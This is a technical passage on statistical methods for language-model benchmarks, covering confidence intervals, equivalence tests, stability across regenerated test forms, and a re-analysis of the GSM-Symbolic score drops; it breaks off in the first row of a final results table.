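A single band can still be too small for a paired comparison. Suppose the first model solves 32 of the 80 hard items and the second solves 24, with 16 solved only by the first and 8 only by the second. The gap on hard items is 10 points, twice the gap on the whole test, but the confidence interval has a half-width of 11.8 points, so it includes zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the normal paired interval contained the true gap too rarely when there were few questions. They recommend a Bayesian version that models the correlation between the two models' results.

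Pairing requires the results for every item, which published scores usually don't include. Miller therefore suggests that reports give the gap between models, its standard error and the correlation between their item results. With the correlation $r$ and the two models' separate standard errors, a reader can calculate the paired one:

$$\text{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

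An evaluator can also work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. If $V$ is the variance of the item-by-item differences, detecting a true gap of $\delta$ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

The 0.84 comes from the 80% requirement. In Miller's example $V$ is 1/9, and detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 independent questions. For the two models above, 400 items can reliably detect a gap of about 5.5 points, but the 80 hard items alone can only detect one of about 16 points. If an evaluator expects a smaller gap on hard problems, it's better to know before generating the form that 80 hard items are too few.

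### False alarms across many bands and models

Splitting scores into bands also multiplies the number of comparisons. An evaluator who compares a new model with ten others in three bands makes 30 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of appearing significant, so the evaluator should expect 1.5 false positives.

If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. The true figure is somewhat lower because all 30 comparisons share the new model's results. But the new model would still have a good chance of seeming to beat some competitor in at least one band, and a press release would likely mention that result.

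The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, the threshold for each falls to 0.17%, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.14. The half-width of the confidence interval for the 10-point gap on hard items would grow from 11.8 to 18.9 points. Standard statistics packages include such corrections, but according to *evalci*, they can't directly read the output of common evaluation software.

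The correction makes real differences harder to detect in a small band, so it makes sense to test fewer comparisons. An evaluator who cares mainly about hard problems can name one comparison in advance, such as the new model against the previous best on the hard band, and test it at the full 5% significance level. The other 29 results are still worth publishing as tentative findings to check on a fresh form of the benchmark.

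### Guidance on reporting uncertainty

Official guidance on evaluations now covers uncertainty, though mostly in general terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document advises third-party evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It also recommends using power analysis, the kind of calculation behind Miller's 969 questions, to choose the number of items where possible. It describes preregistration, or agreeing on an approach before collecting data, as best practice.

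In January 2026, NIST published a draft of more detailed practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for public comment. One of its three main parts covers analyzing and reporting results. In a separate publication on benchmark and generalized accuracy the following month, NIST asked evaluators to state which of the two they are estimating.

NIST found that the ordinary standard error gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of questions. A mixed model, which estimates language models' ability and question difficulty together, gave narrower intervals but requires more assumptions.

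Intervals in published evaluations may often be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the running example, the reported ±3.5 points should be between about ±6 and ±9.

Miller's suggested format would help readers judge this. It puts the standard error in parentheses beneath each score and lists the number of questions, and the number of groups if the questions are related. For a form with quotas, it would also help to add a line for each band with the number of items, the score and a Wilson interval.

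The international guidance advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and keep another part, typically 20% to 30% of the items, for the final score, so that they don't tune the prompts to the test itself. On a small benchmark, this leaves few items to score. With 400 items, only 80 to 120 would remain, including just 16 to 24 in the hard band, and the half-width for a model at 78% would be 7 to 9 points.

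With a generator, the evaluator can adjust the prompts on an old form, or on a spare one generated for the purpose, and use all 400 new items for the final score.

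## How to test whether scores are stable across forms

With a working generator, an evaluator can produce 20 forms as easily as one and check whether they give the same results. People who call a benchmark stable can mean any of these:

- Each model's expected score changes by less than some margin, such as 3 points, from form to form.
- The models stay in the same order.
- A model's scores vary between forms no more than chance would make them.

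A benchmark can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Suppose three models take an original form and two new ones:

| Model | Original form | Harder new form | Matched new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 71% | 77% |
| B | 77% | 70% | 78% |
| C | 60% | 53% | 61% |

Every model scores 7 points lower on the harder form, but the ranking stays the same. On the matched form, scores change by at most one point, but A and B swap ranks.

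Whether scores vary more than chance predicts is a separate question from how stable they are, because chance variation depends on the size of the form. With the running example's mix and only 25 items per form, chance produces a standard deviation of about 7 points. A model could score 72% on one form and 88% on the next by chance alone, but nobody would call those scores stable. With 10,000 items per form, chance produces a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, so an observed standard deviation of 0.8 points would be clear evidence of variation beyond chance, even though few people would care about a variation that small.

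### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

An ordinary significance test that finds no difference between two forms is common but weak evidence that their scores are stable, because the test can miss a difference if its sample is too small.

In the running example, a model's score on a 400-item form has a standard error of 1.8 points. The difference between two independent forms has a standard error of 2.5 points, so an observed difference must exceed 5 points to be significant. If the new form really lowers the model's expected score by 4 points, the test will miss it about 65% of the time. With 50 items per form, even a 13-point difference wouldn't be significant. An evaluator who treated a nonsignificant difference as evidence of stability would therefore find that evidence easier to get with fewer items.

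Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model, whose parameters are stored with fewer bits to save memory, performs as well as the original. The claims came from papers, model descriptions and software documentation. In none of them did developers state in advance how large a difference would still count as equal. Developers of regenerated benchmarks can easily omit this too when they claim that scores are stable across forms.

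### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference worth ignoring. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's expected scores on the two kinds of form, the test starts from the assumption that the difference is too large and looks for evidence against it:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < m.$$

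The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), each at the 5% level. One test checks for a drop of $m$ or more and the other for a rise of $m$ or more. The forms count as equivalent only if the tests rule out both. A shortcut is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

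Here are four possible results for the running example, with a margin of 3 points:

| Items per form | Observed drop | 90% interval for the drop | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.0 | −0.2 to 8.2 | No | No |
| 400 | 0.0 | −4.2 to 4.2 | No | No |
| 2,400 | 0.5 | −1.2 to 2.2 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Yes | Yes |

The top row is the model that scored 78% on the old form and 74% on the new one. The forms are too small to establish either a difference or equivalence. The second row shows that two 400-item forms can't pass an equivalence test at a 3-point margin even if the model gets exactly the same score on both.

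The required number of items follows from the interval. To pass, the observed difference has to be smaller than $m$ minus 1.645 standard errors. If the true difference is zero, the observed one falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. So for 80% power, the margin must equal $1.645 + 1.28$ standard errors, which gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \cdot 2v}{m^2}.$$

Here $v$ is the average variance of an item result within a difficulty band. In the example, it is 0.5 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.1875 + 0.2 × 0.24, or 0.128. With $m = 0.03$, the formula gives about 2,400 items per form, six times the size of the original test. If the forms truly differ by 1 point, each form needs about 4,000 items for an 80% chance of passing.

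Singh gives a similar formula but uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which would be right if the estimate could err in only one direction. When there is no true difference, it can err in either direction, so two equal models tested at Singh's sample sizes would pass about 60% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

If both forms use the same templates, the number of items needed falls from about 2,400 to about 1,700, given the variances assumed earlier (0.03 for instances and 0.06 for attempts).

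Stability is harder to show when the original benchmark is small. Suppose the old test has 400 handwritten items and the evaluator wants to show that a new generator matches the wider population those items came from. Generating more items doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the old ones, so even with unlimited new items, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 5.2 points.

### Choosing the margin

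An equivalence test with too wide a margin can pass forms whose scores differ meaningfully. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean, with a 10-point margin fixed in advance. All the models analysed passed, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean. With 2,400 puzzles per language, that 5-point gap is probably not due to chance. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for deciding whether a language is a serious obstacle, but it would be far too wide for a regenerated benchmark, because the altered difficulty mix in the running example moved the score by only 5.5 points.

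*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. Both also reported results for other margins. For a regenerated benchmark, the margin should be smaller than the effect the evaluator wants to detect. For example, someone looking for a 4-point drop caused by memorization can't accept forms that might differ by 5 points in difficulty.

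*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass, so readers can apply a different margin from the evaluator's. With the same 635 test cases, one pair of systems passed at the planned margin of 5 points, while a second pair would have needed a margin of 7 points and a third 12.

### Testing for excess variance

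An equivalence test compares two averages. With many forms, the evaluator can also check whether the scores are more spread out than they should be. Let $k$ be the number of forms, $s$ the standard deviation of one model's scores on them, and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation expected from sampling alone. If chance is the only source of variation, then

$$X = \frac{(k-1)\,s^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For 20 forms, $X$ averages 19 and exceeds 30.1 only 5% of the time. With 400 items per form, $\sigma_0$ is 1.8 points, so the threshold is $1.8 \times \sqrt{30.1/19}$, or about 2.25 points. If the observed standard deviation is 2.6 points, the forms vary by more than sampling noise explains. Subtracting the variances gives an estimate of the excess, $\sqrt{2.6^2 - 1.8^2}$, or about 1.9 points.

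The right value of $\sigma_0$ depends on how the evaluator draws the forms:

| How the 400 items are drawn | Expected standard deviation | Threshold for 20 forms |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a fixed difficulty mix | 1.8 points | 2.25 points |
| From the same templates every time | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| From 100 new templates every time, four instances each | 2.4 points | 3.0 points |

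An evaluator who applies the 2.25-point threshold will miss some real variation when reusing templates and get false alarms when using new ones.

A significant result can have more than one cause. The random choices in one form may have had something in common, such as a single topic the program picked for the whole form. Or a fault in the scoring or the server may have affected entire runs, as probably happened with Llama 3.1 8B in the repeated-run experiment by Zhang, Cai and Chen. Scoring the same form several times would help separate these explanations.

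A non-significant result does not show that the forms are equally difficult. If their true difficulty varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, a test using 20 forms of 400 items would detect this variation only 24% of the time. With 1,600 items per form, the chance rises to 82%. It is therefore better to report an upper limit on the variation as well. For the 400-item forms, even if the observed standard deviation of scores is exactly the expected 1.8 points, true difficulty could still vary with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points, at 95% confidence.

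Choi and colleagues' results show why the expected spread matters. The researchers adjusted each puzzle generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored within 10 points of a target: 75% for easy puzzles, 50% for medium and 25% for hard. They then generated fresh puzzles for eight tasks. In all eight, the easy puzzles remained easier than the medium ones and the medium ones easier than the hard ones, but only 20 of the 24 scores stayed within 10 points of their targets. They conclude that regeneration preserves absolute difficulty only approximately.

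That may be too pessimistic. They measured each original score on 100 puzzles. If the fresh sets were the same size and the original scores were spread evenly across the permitted ranges, chance alone would put about six of the 24 scores outside those ranges, so four misses are no sign that the difficulty changed.

The highest and lowest scores are a poor substitute for the standard deviation because the gap between them grows with the number of forms. The gap is typically about twice the standard deviation with four forms and nearly four times with 20. *AQA-Bench* (Yang, Zhao and Xie, 2024), for example, generated four sets of 400 test cases for each of several search problems and reported the distance from the average to the best and worst results.

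In their results, the small model Vicuna-7B's score on a number-guessing game was perfectly stable because it had the worst possible error on all four sets. A model that fails or solves everything will get the same score on almost any form, so a stability test needs models with scores well away from 0% and 100%.

### DeReLab's 20 seeds

Sadhu and colleagues ran one of the more thorough reseeding tests on DeReLab, which generates problems in which new facts overturn old conclusions. They used 20 seeds in two settings, chains of general rules and unbranched hierarchies of kinds. Each seed produced 30 conversations per setting, and eight models answered all of them. They tested only the easy version of each setting and left out the tree-shaped problems.

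They report an intraclass correlation of 0.949, with a 95% interval from 0.938 to 0.963. This means that about 95% of the variance in scores was between the 16 combinations of model and setting, and about 5% was between seeds within a combination. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether results from some seeds rank higher than results from others, was not significant for any of the 16 combinations (the lowest p-value was 0.07). The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, ranged from 3.1% to 7.9%.

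Sadhu and colleagues conclude that scores are highly reproducible across seeds. The intraclass correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its value depends on how much the models differ from one another.

The average scores of the 16 combinations ranged from 46.7% to 93.2%, with a standard deviation of about 14.2 points. Within a combination, the standard deviation between seeds was typically 3.3 points, so the correlation is about $14.2^2/(14.2^2 + 3.3^2)$, or 0.95. If the eight models had been closely matched, so that the averages had a standard deviation of 3 points, the same variation between seeds would have given a correlation of about 0.45. For the same reason, adding a very weak model to the panel would make the benchmark look more stable even if the questions stayed the same.

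Individual scores varied considerably between seeds. On hierarchies, the small model Gemma-4-E4B averaged 68.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With 20 seeds, that typically means a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst scores. The ranking of closely matched models can also change from seed to seed. On rule chains, Gemma-4-12B averaged 79.1% and Gemma-4-26B-A4B averaged 79.0%, so either is about equally likely to score higher on a given seed.

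The Kruskal–Wallis results are stronger evidence of stability than non-significant p-values alone would normally be. With 20 seeds, the test statistic averages 19 by chance. It averaged 18.5 across the 16 combinations, so the scores varied about as much as expected from samples of 30 conversations. A substantial difference in difficulty between seeds would probably have pushed the average well above 19, although the 16 results aren't independent because all the models answered the same questions.

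The evidence supports the claim that scores vary across DeReLab's forms no more than chance would predict, at least in the easy settings. But 30 conversations are too few to estimate a score precisely. The main benchmark uses 150 per setting, which should reduce the typical standard deviation from 3.3 to about 1.5 points. The hard settings need their own test because their conversations contain several times as many related questions.

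### A curve that flattens by construction

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with seven kinds of problem, written by language models. A "teacher" model writes a problem, such as a paragraph with one sentence that doesn't belong. An "orchestrator" model checks it and a "student" model tries to solve it. Whenever the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version, until the student fails or the process reaches a limit.

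To test stability, the researchers used Gemini-2.0-Flash in all three roles and measured the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini. They began with 50 problems of each kind, added 50 more in every round until there were 1,000, and plotted accuracy after each round. The curves stayed largely flat, and the researchers concluded that the protocol is statistically stable across runs.

Successive points on these curves share most of their data. The point at 550 problems includes all 500 problems from the previous point, so the two can hardly differ much. If accuracy on the final 50 problems had been 20 percentage points lower than on the other 950, the accuracy plotted at the end would have fallen by only 1 percentage point. Any cumulative average flattens out like this, whether or not the later problems resemble the earlier ones.

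The shaded band around the curve has a similar defect. It measures how far the accuracies are from their final-round values, so it must shrink to zero at the end.

The experiment produced the data for a proper test. The 20 batches of 350 new problems are separate forms, and the researchers could have plotted the accuracy on each one. If the batches were equally difficult, those accuracies should have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, judging by GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on problems from the same generator in the main experiment. A value above 2.9 would suggest that the batches differed in difficulty.

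The experiment also can't show whether rankings are stable, because it tested only one model. Yoa and colleagues provide some evidence in another experiment, with Claude-4-Sonnet as the teacher, Gemini-2.0-Flash as the student and GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They compared the results with averages from benchmarks on which one model had played every role. Gemini-2.0-Flash fell from first place to third, from 58.9% to 54.6%, while GPT-4o rose from third to first. The researchers consider the order broadly preserved, and most of the gaps are small. But Gemini-2.0-Flash's fall is what one would expect when the protocol keeps problems because that model failed them, so changing the student may change which model ranks first.

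### Stability of rankings

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, measure the stability of rankings directly. Their system generates fresh prompts to test four behaviors: refusing harmful requests (safety), avoiding false statements (hallucination), answering harmless requests that sound dangerous (over-refusal), and protecting personal data (privacy). They generated each test three times and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's rank correlation,

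$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The stability score is $(1+\tau)/2$. If there are no ties, this is the share of model pairs that keep their order from one run to another. Two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5 rather than zero.

| Test | Stability score | Pairs that swap order | Pairs more than 3 points apart |
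|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.978 | 2% | 87% |
| Safety | 0.966 | 3% | 83% |
| Over-refusal | 0.927 | 7% | 74% |
| Hallucination | 0.868 | 13% | 62% |

Rankings were most stable on the tests where models' scores were furthest apart. On the hallucination test, nearly all the models in the main comparison scored between 85.6% and 92.9%, so small changes could reorder them. The stability score, like the intraclass correlation, therefore depends partly on which models are compared. Models with close scores will unavoidably swap places on some forms. In the earlier paired comparison on a 400-item form, the gap between two models had a standard error of about 2 points, which means a model that is truly 1 point better will come out behind on 31% of forms, and one that is 5 points better on fewer than 1%.

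The privacy score may also look more stable because its runs differed less from each other. Each run of the other three tests created new prompts from scratch, while for privacy the program filled templates with new invented personal details, which removes most of the variation between templates.

Deniz and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the stability score and the share of model pairs more than 1 point apart, so a test that is stable but can't separate models doesn't get a high overall mark. This is sensible, but neither component would change if a new run were harder and every model scored 10 points lower. Rank correlation can therefore support a leaderboard without showing that 78% on the new run is equivalent to 78% on the old one.

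They also regenerated the hallucination questions with a stronger panel of models guiding the process, and this experiment does provide evidence about difficulty. On average, 26.1% of models failed a question in the original pool and 26.2% in the new one. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.81, which alone would be weak evidence that the pools are equally difficult. But the pools had 4,668 and 4,745 questions, and with that many independent questions, the 90% interval for the difference can't extend much beyond 1.5 points either way, so the pools would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

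### A check to run on a new benchmark

The following procedure uses the 400-item example. Other benchmarks will need their own variances.

1. Write down which claim matters and fix the margin before generating anything. For a ranking, name the smallest gap between models that should survive regeneration.
2. Freeze the generator code, prompts, model settings and scoring program. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting answers moved one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.
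3. Choose several models with scores well away from 0% and 100%, including at least one that can't have trained on the old items.
4. Generate 20 forms with different seeds and the same difficulty mix. Remove items that appear in more than one form, and score every model on every form.
5. Run each model several times on one form to measure its attempt variance.
6. Calculate the standard deviation of each model's 20 scores and compare it with the value expected for that way of drawing items. If it is above the threshold (2.25 points for independent items), compare the forms band by band and template by template before going further.
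7. Pool at least six of the new forms, which gives 2,400 items, and compare them with the same number of items from the old version of the generator. Check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin, for each model and, with more items, for each difficulty band.
8. For every pair of models, count how many of the 20 forms reverse their order, and list the count beside the average gap. Reversals between models a point apart are normal. Frequent reversals between models 5 points apart suggest that the forms test different skills.
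9. Publish the 20 scores for each model, the item-level results and the smallest margin at which the forms pass, so that readers who need a stricter margin can apply it.

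## A test case: did GSM-Symbolic get harder or did models memorize?

GSM-Symbolic is the best-studied regenerated benchmark, and researchers still disagree about what its results mean. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues scored 25 models on 50 forms, each with one new version of each of the same 100 GSM8K questions. The gap between the best and worst form was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. They also reported that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the 100 original questions than on a typical new form.

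Mirzadeh and colleagues offered two explanations. One was contamination. The other was that the models were matching each question to similar solutions from their training data instead of reasoning, so changes in names or numbers could cause errors. The memorization explanation is still common. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) repeats it as a reason to prefer GSM-Symbolic to GSM8K.

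Here are the results for eight of the models. The last column gives the standard deviation to expect if every form contained 100 independent questions.

| Model | Originals | New forms, average | Measured standard deviation | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |
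| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |

The paper states that every model's performance dropped, but its chart of the drops compares scores on the new questions with scores on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions. o1-mini and Llama3-8b-instruct did slightly better on the new questions than on the 100 original questions used to make the templates.

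### The spread between forms

If a model solves 80% of questions, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. Across 50 such sets of questions, the gap between the best and worst score averages about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. Chance alone can therefore explain a 12-point gap.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this argument in a November 2024 critique, later revised as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* in ICLR Blogposts. They noticed that the scores varied even less than they would if the questions were independent, and suggested that this was because questions from the same template are related. The variance formula supports this explanation, since all 50 forms share their templates. For Gemma2-9b-it, the measured variance is 9.0 squared points, compared with 16.5 expected for independent questions, which implies that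 about 45% of the variance lies between templates. Enevoldsen and colleagues' multilingual version of the benchmark gave a similar figure.

The measured standard deviations also account for the reported gaps almost exactly. Multiplying them by 4.5 gives 13.5 points for Gemma2-9b-it and 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong standard. In their view, a model would get every version of a question right if it truly understood the question and every version wrong if it didn't, so its score would hardly vary. They compare this to a student who can do grade-school math but not high-school math. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the student would score 50% every time.

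Ivanova and colleagues object that people and models also make arithmetic slips, which vary with the numbers. But some of the variation remains when the numbers stay the same. On forms that changed only the names, Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. This implies that two versions of a question with different names got different results about 8% of the time. With new names and new numbers, the figure is about 18%.

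So the spread is no larger than chance would produce, but it still shows some inconsistency. Part of the 8% may be run-to-run noise.

The spread of scores also grew on harder questions. For Gemma2-9b-it, the standard deviation doubled to 6.0 points on questions with two added clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such increases as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming more difficult. Ivanova and colleagues point out that chance variation grows anyway as accuracy approaches 50%, and this model's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8%.

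That is only part of the explanation, because with 100 independent questions the standard deviation would rise only from 4.1 to 4.9 points. The hardest forms may have had fewer questions. Qiu later resampled the same benchmark using 250 templates across three levels of difficulty, which leaves 50 for the hardest level if the other two have 100 each. With 50 independent questions, the expected standard deviation is 7.0 points.

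### Three ways to test the same drop

The lower average on the new questions is harder to dismiss. For Gemma2-9b-it the drop was 7.9 points, and whether that is statistically significant depends on what the test treats as subject to chance:

| Comparison | What can vary by chance | Standard error | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample t-test | Only the new forms | 0.4 points | 19 standard errors |
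| Two independent samples | Both sets, as unrelated questions | 4.1 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| Same templates | The originals, as one more draw from each template | 3.0 points | 2.6 standard errors |

Mirzadeh and colleagues used the one-sample test and found significant differences for nearly all the models they tested this way. But this test treats the score on the originals as exact, although that score comes from only 100 questions.

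Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets as independent samples. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that their results aren't significant under those assumptions, which they don't accept.

Treating the sets as unrelated makes the test too likely to miss a real difference, because every new question has an original from the same template. The "same templates" comparison uses the measured spread between new forms to test whether the original form is an unusually easy draw. It assumes that the original numbers come from the same distribution as the new ones, so a significant result could mean either that models memorized the original questions or that the new ones are harder.

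The published table also seems to contain copying errors. It lists five base models with exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions. Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found involve these base models. Gemma-7b appeared to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama3-8b appeared to rise from 61.0% to 74.6%. When Długosz and colleagues reran both models, Gemma-7b barely changed, from 48.0% to 47.7%, and Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

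Counting each of the five pairs once leaves 20 distinct results. By the same-templates comparison, 7 of those 20 show a significant drop.

Testing several models together gives a little more evidence of a decline. Ivanova and colleagues chose seven models that were as unrelated as possible and checked whether their scores tended to fall. The ICLR Blogposts version reports a p-value of 0.047 using the largest model in each family and 0.078 using the smallest. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so adding more models can't rule out the possibility that those questions happened to have easy numbers, which would raise every model's score.

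### A separate effect for each template

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models and analysed the results question by question. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. For version $i$ of template $t$, it is

$$\log\frac{p_{ti}}{1-p_{ti}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ti} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $p_{ti}$ is the chance of a right answer, and $V_{ti}$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term $u_t$ describes how much easier or harder template $t$ is than average. The name "mixed" comes from combining a fixed effect, $\beta_1$, shared by every template, with random effects, $u_t$, that differ between templates. Without $u_t$, the original and 50 new versions of Sophie's toy problem would count as 51 unrelated questions.

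Raising $e$ to the power $\beta_1$ gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a right answer change on new versions. For Gemma-2-9b it is 0.43. If this model solved the original version of a question 80% of the time, its odds would fall from 4 to 1 on the original to 1.72 to 1 on new versions, a solve rate of 63%. For a question it solved 98% of the time, the rate would fall only to about 95%. The model's overall accuracy fell from 69.0% to 61.1%, a smaller drop than the odds ratio might suggest, because it nearly always solved some templates and nearly always failed others.

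To calculate p-values, the researchers resampled whole templates 2,000 times and refitted the statistical model each time. The change was significant for 8 of the 20 language models. After they corrected for testing 20 models, only Phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant. With a simpler calculation they tried first, the change was significant for 10 models, so the count depends partly on the method.

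They conclude that the drop is much less common than the original paper suggested. But 19 of the 20 models did worse on the new questions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The models aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than 19 heads in 20 coin tosses. Still, it suggests a common cause, which could be contamination or harder questions.

### Bigger numbers

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, meaning that the share of numbers at or below a given size differed between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treats numbers from the same template as independent, which makes the p-value too small. The original paper's count of three-digit answers shows a shift in the same direction.

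To find out how much this matters, they measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n.$$

Sophie's original problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its $\gamma$ is 5.1. Maya's version has 12, 47, 30 and 209, for a $\gamma$ of 6.5, and Lucy's has 88, 63, 95 and 433, for 8.4. The researchers then added $\gamma$ to the statistical model, which estimates the effect of a new version at a given number size. These are the results for the eight models with significant drops:

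| Model | Originals | New versions | Odds ratio | Adjusted for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
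| Gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Adjusting for number size removed statistical significance for half of the models, but it explained only about a fifth of the total effect across all eight. Gemma-2b lost significance, with its p-value rising from 0.030 to 0.081, even though its odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49. Number size accounts for about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, measured in log odds, and none of it for Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B.

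That may be an underestimate, because $\gamma$ ignores fractions and decimals and doesn't distinguish an easy addition from a hard division.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect of bigger numbers on Sophie's problem by testing two models on plain addition. They replaced the template's ranges with smaller ones that include the original values, such as 4 to 40 bouncy balls instead of 85 to 199. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all three calculations right rose from 82.1% to 86.6%. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. But this is one template, with an unusually large increase in its numbers.

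Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For a solution with three or four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, much less than the model's 7.9-point drop.

Another way to separate arithmetic from reasoning is to let a computer do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write short Python programs instead of worked solutions. Phi-2's accuracy on the new questions rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its 63.0% on the originals. It could evidently work out the steps for many new questions it had failed before. Part of the improvement may come from the format, since Phi-2 often gave no answer with the standard prompt.

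With that prompt, the number effect was no longer significant for any model, and only Phi-3.5-mini still had a significant drop, with a p-value just under 0.05. When the prompt also asked the models to write out the given quantities and the goal, none had a significant drop.

### Why 100 originals are too few

The re-analysis doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A model's scores on the new forms had a standard deviation of about 3.0 points, so if the originals are equivalent to one more form, the drop has a standard error of about 3.0 points. A drop would have to be at least 8.5 points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

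Suppose all 20 models truly did 5 points worse on the new questions. Each would then have about a 38% chance of showing a significant drop, so we would expect 7 or 8 significant results. Długosz and colleagues found 8, which is consistent with a universal 5-point drop but also with a mix of large drops and no drops.

An equivalence test would also be inconclusive, because even if a model scored exactly the same on both sets, the 90% interval for the drop would run from −5 to 5 points. Generating more new versions would barely narrow the interval. Detecting a 3-point drop in a single model would require turning about 800 GSM8K questions into templates.

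### What each explanation has in its favor

The best-documented explanation for the drop is that GSM-Symbolic's questions use bigger numbers, which some of the models are sensitive to. But the increase doesn't seem large enough to explain the whole drop for every model. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral other than patterns learned from training data.

Another experiment from the original paper also fits contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave six models forms in which they changed only the names, only the numbers, or both. The average scores were:

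| Questions | Average of six models |
|---|---|
| Originals | 84.5% |
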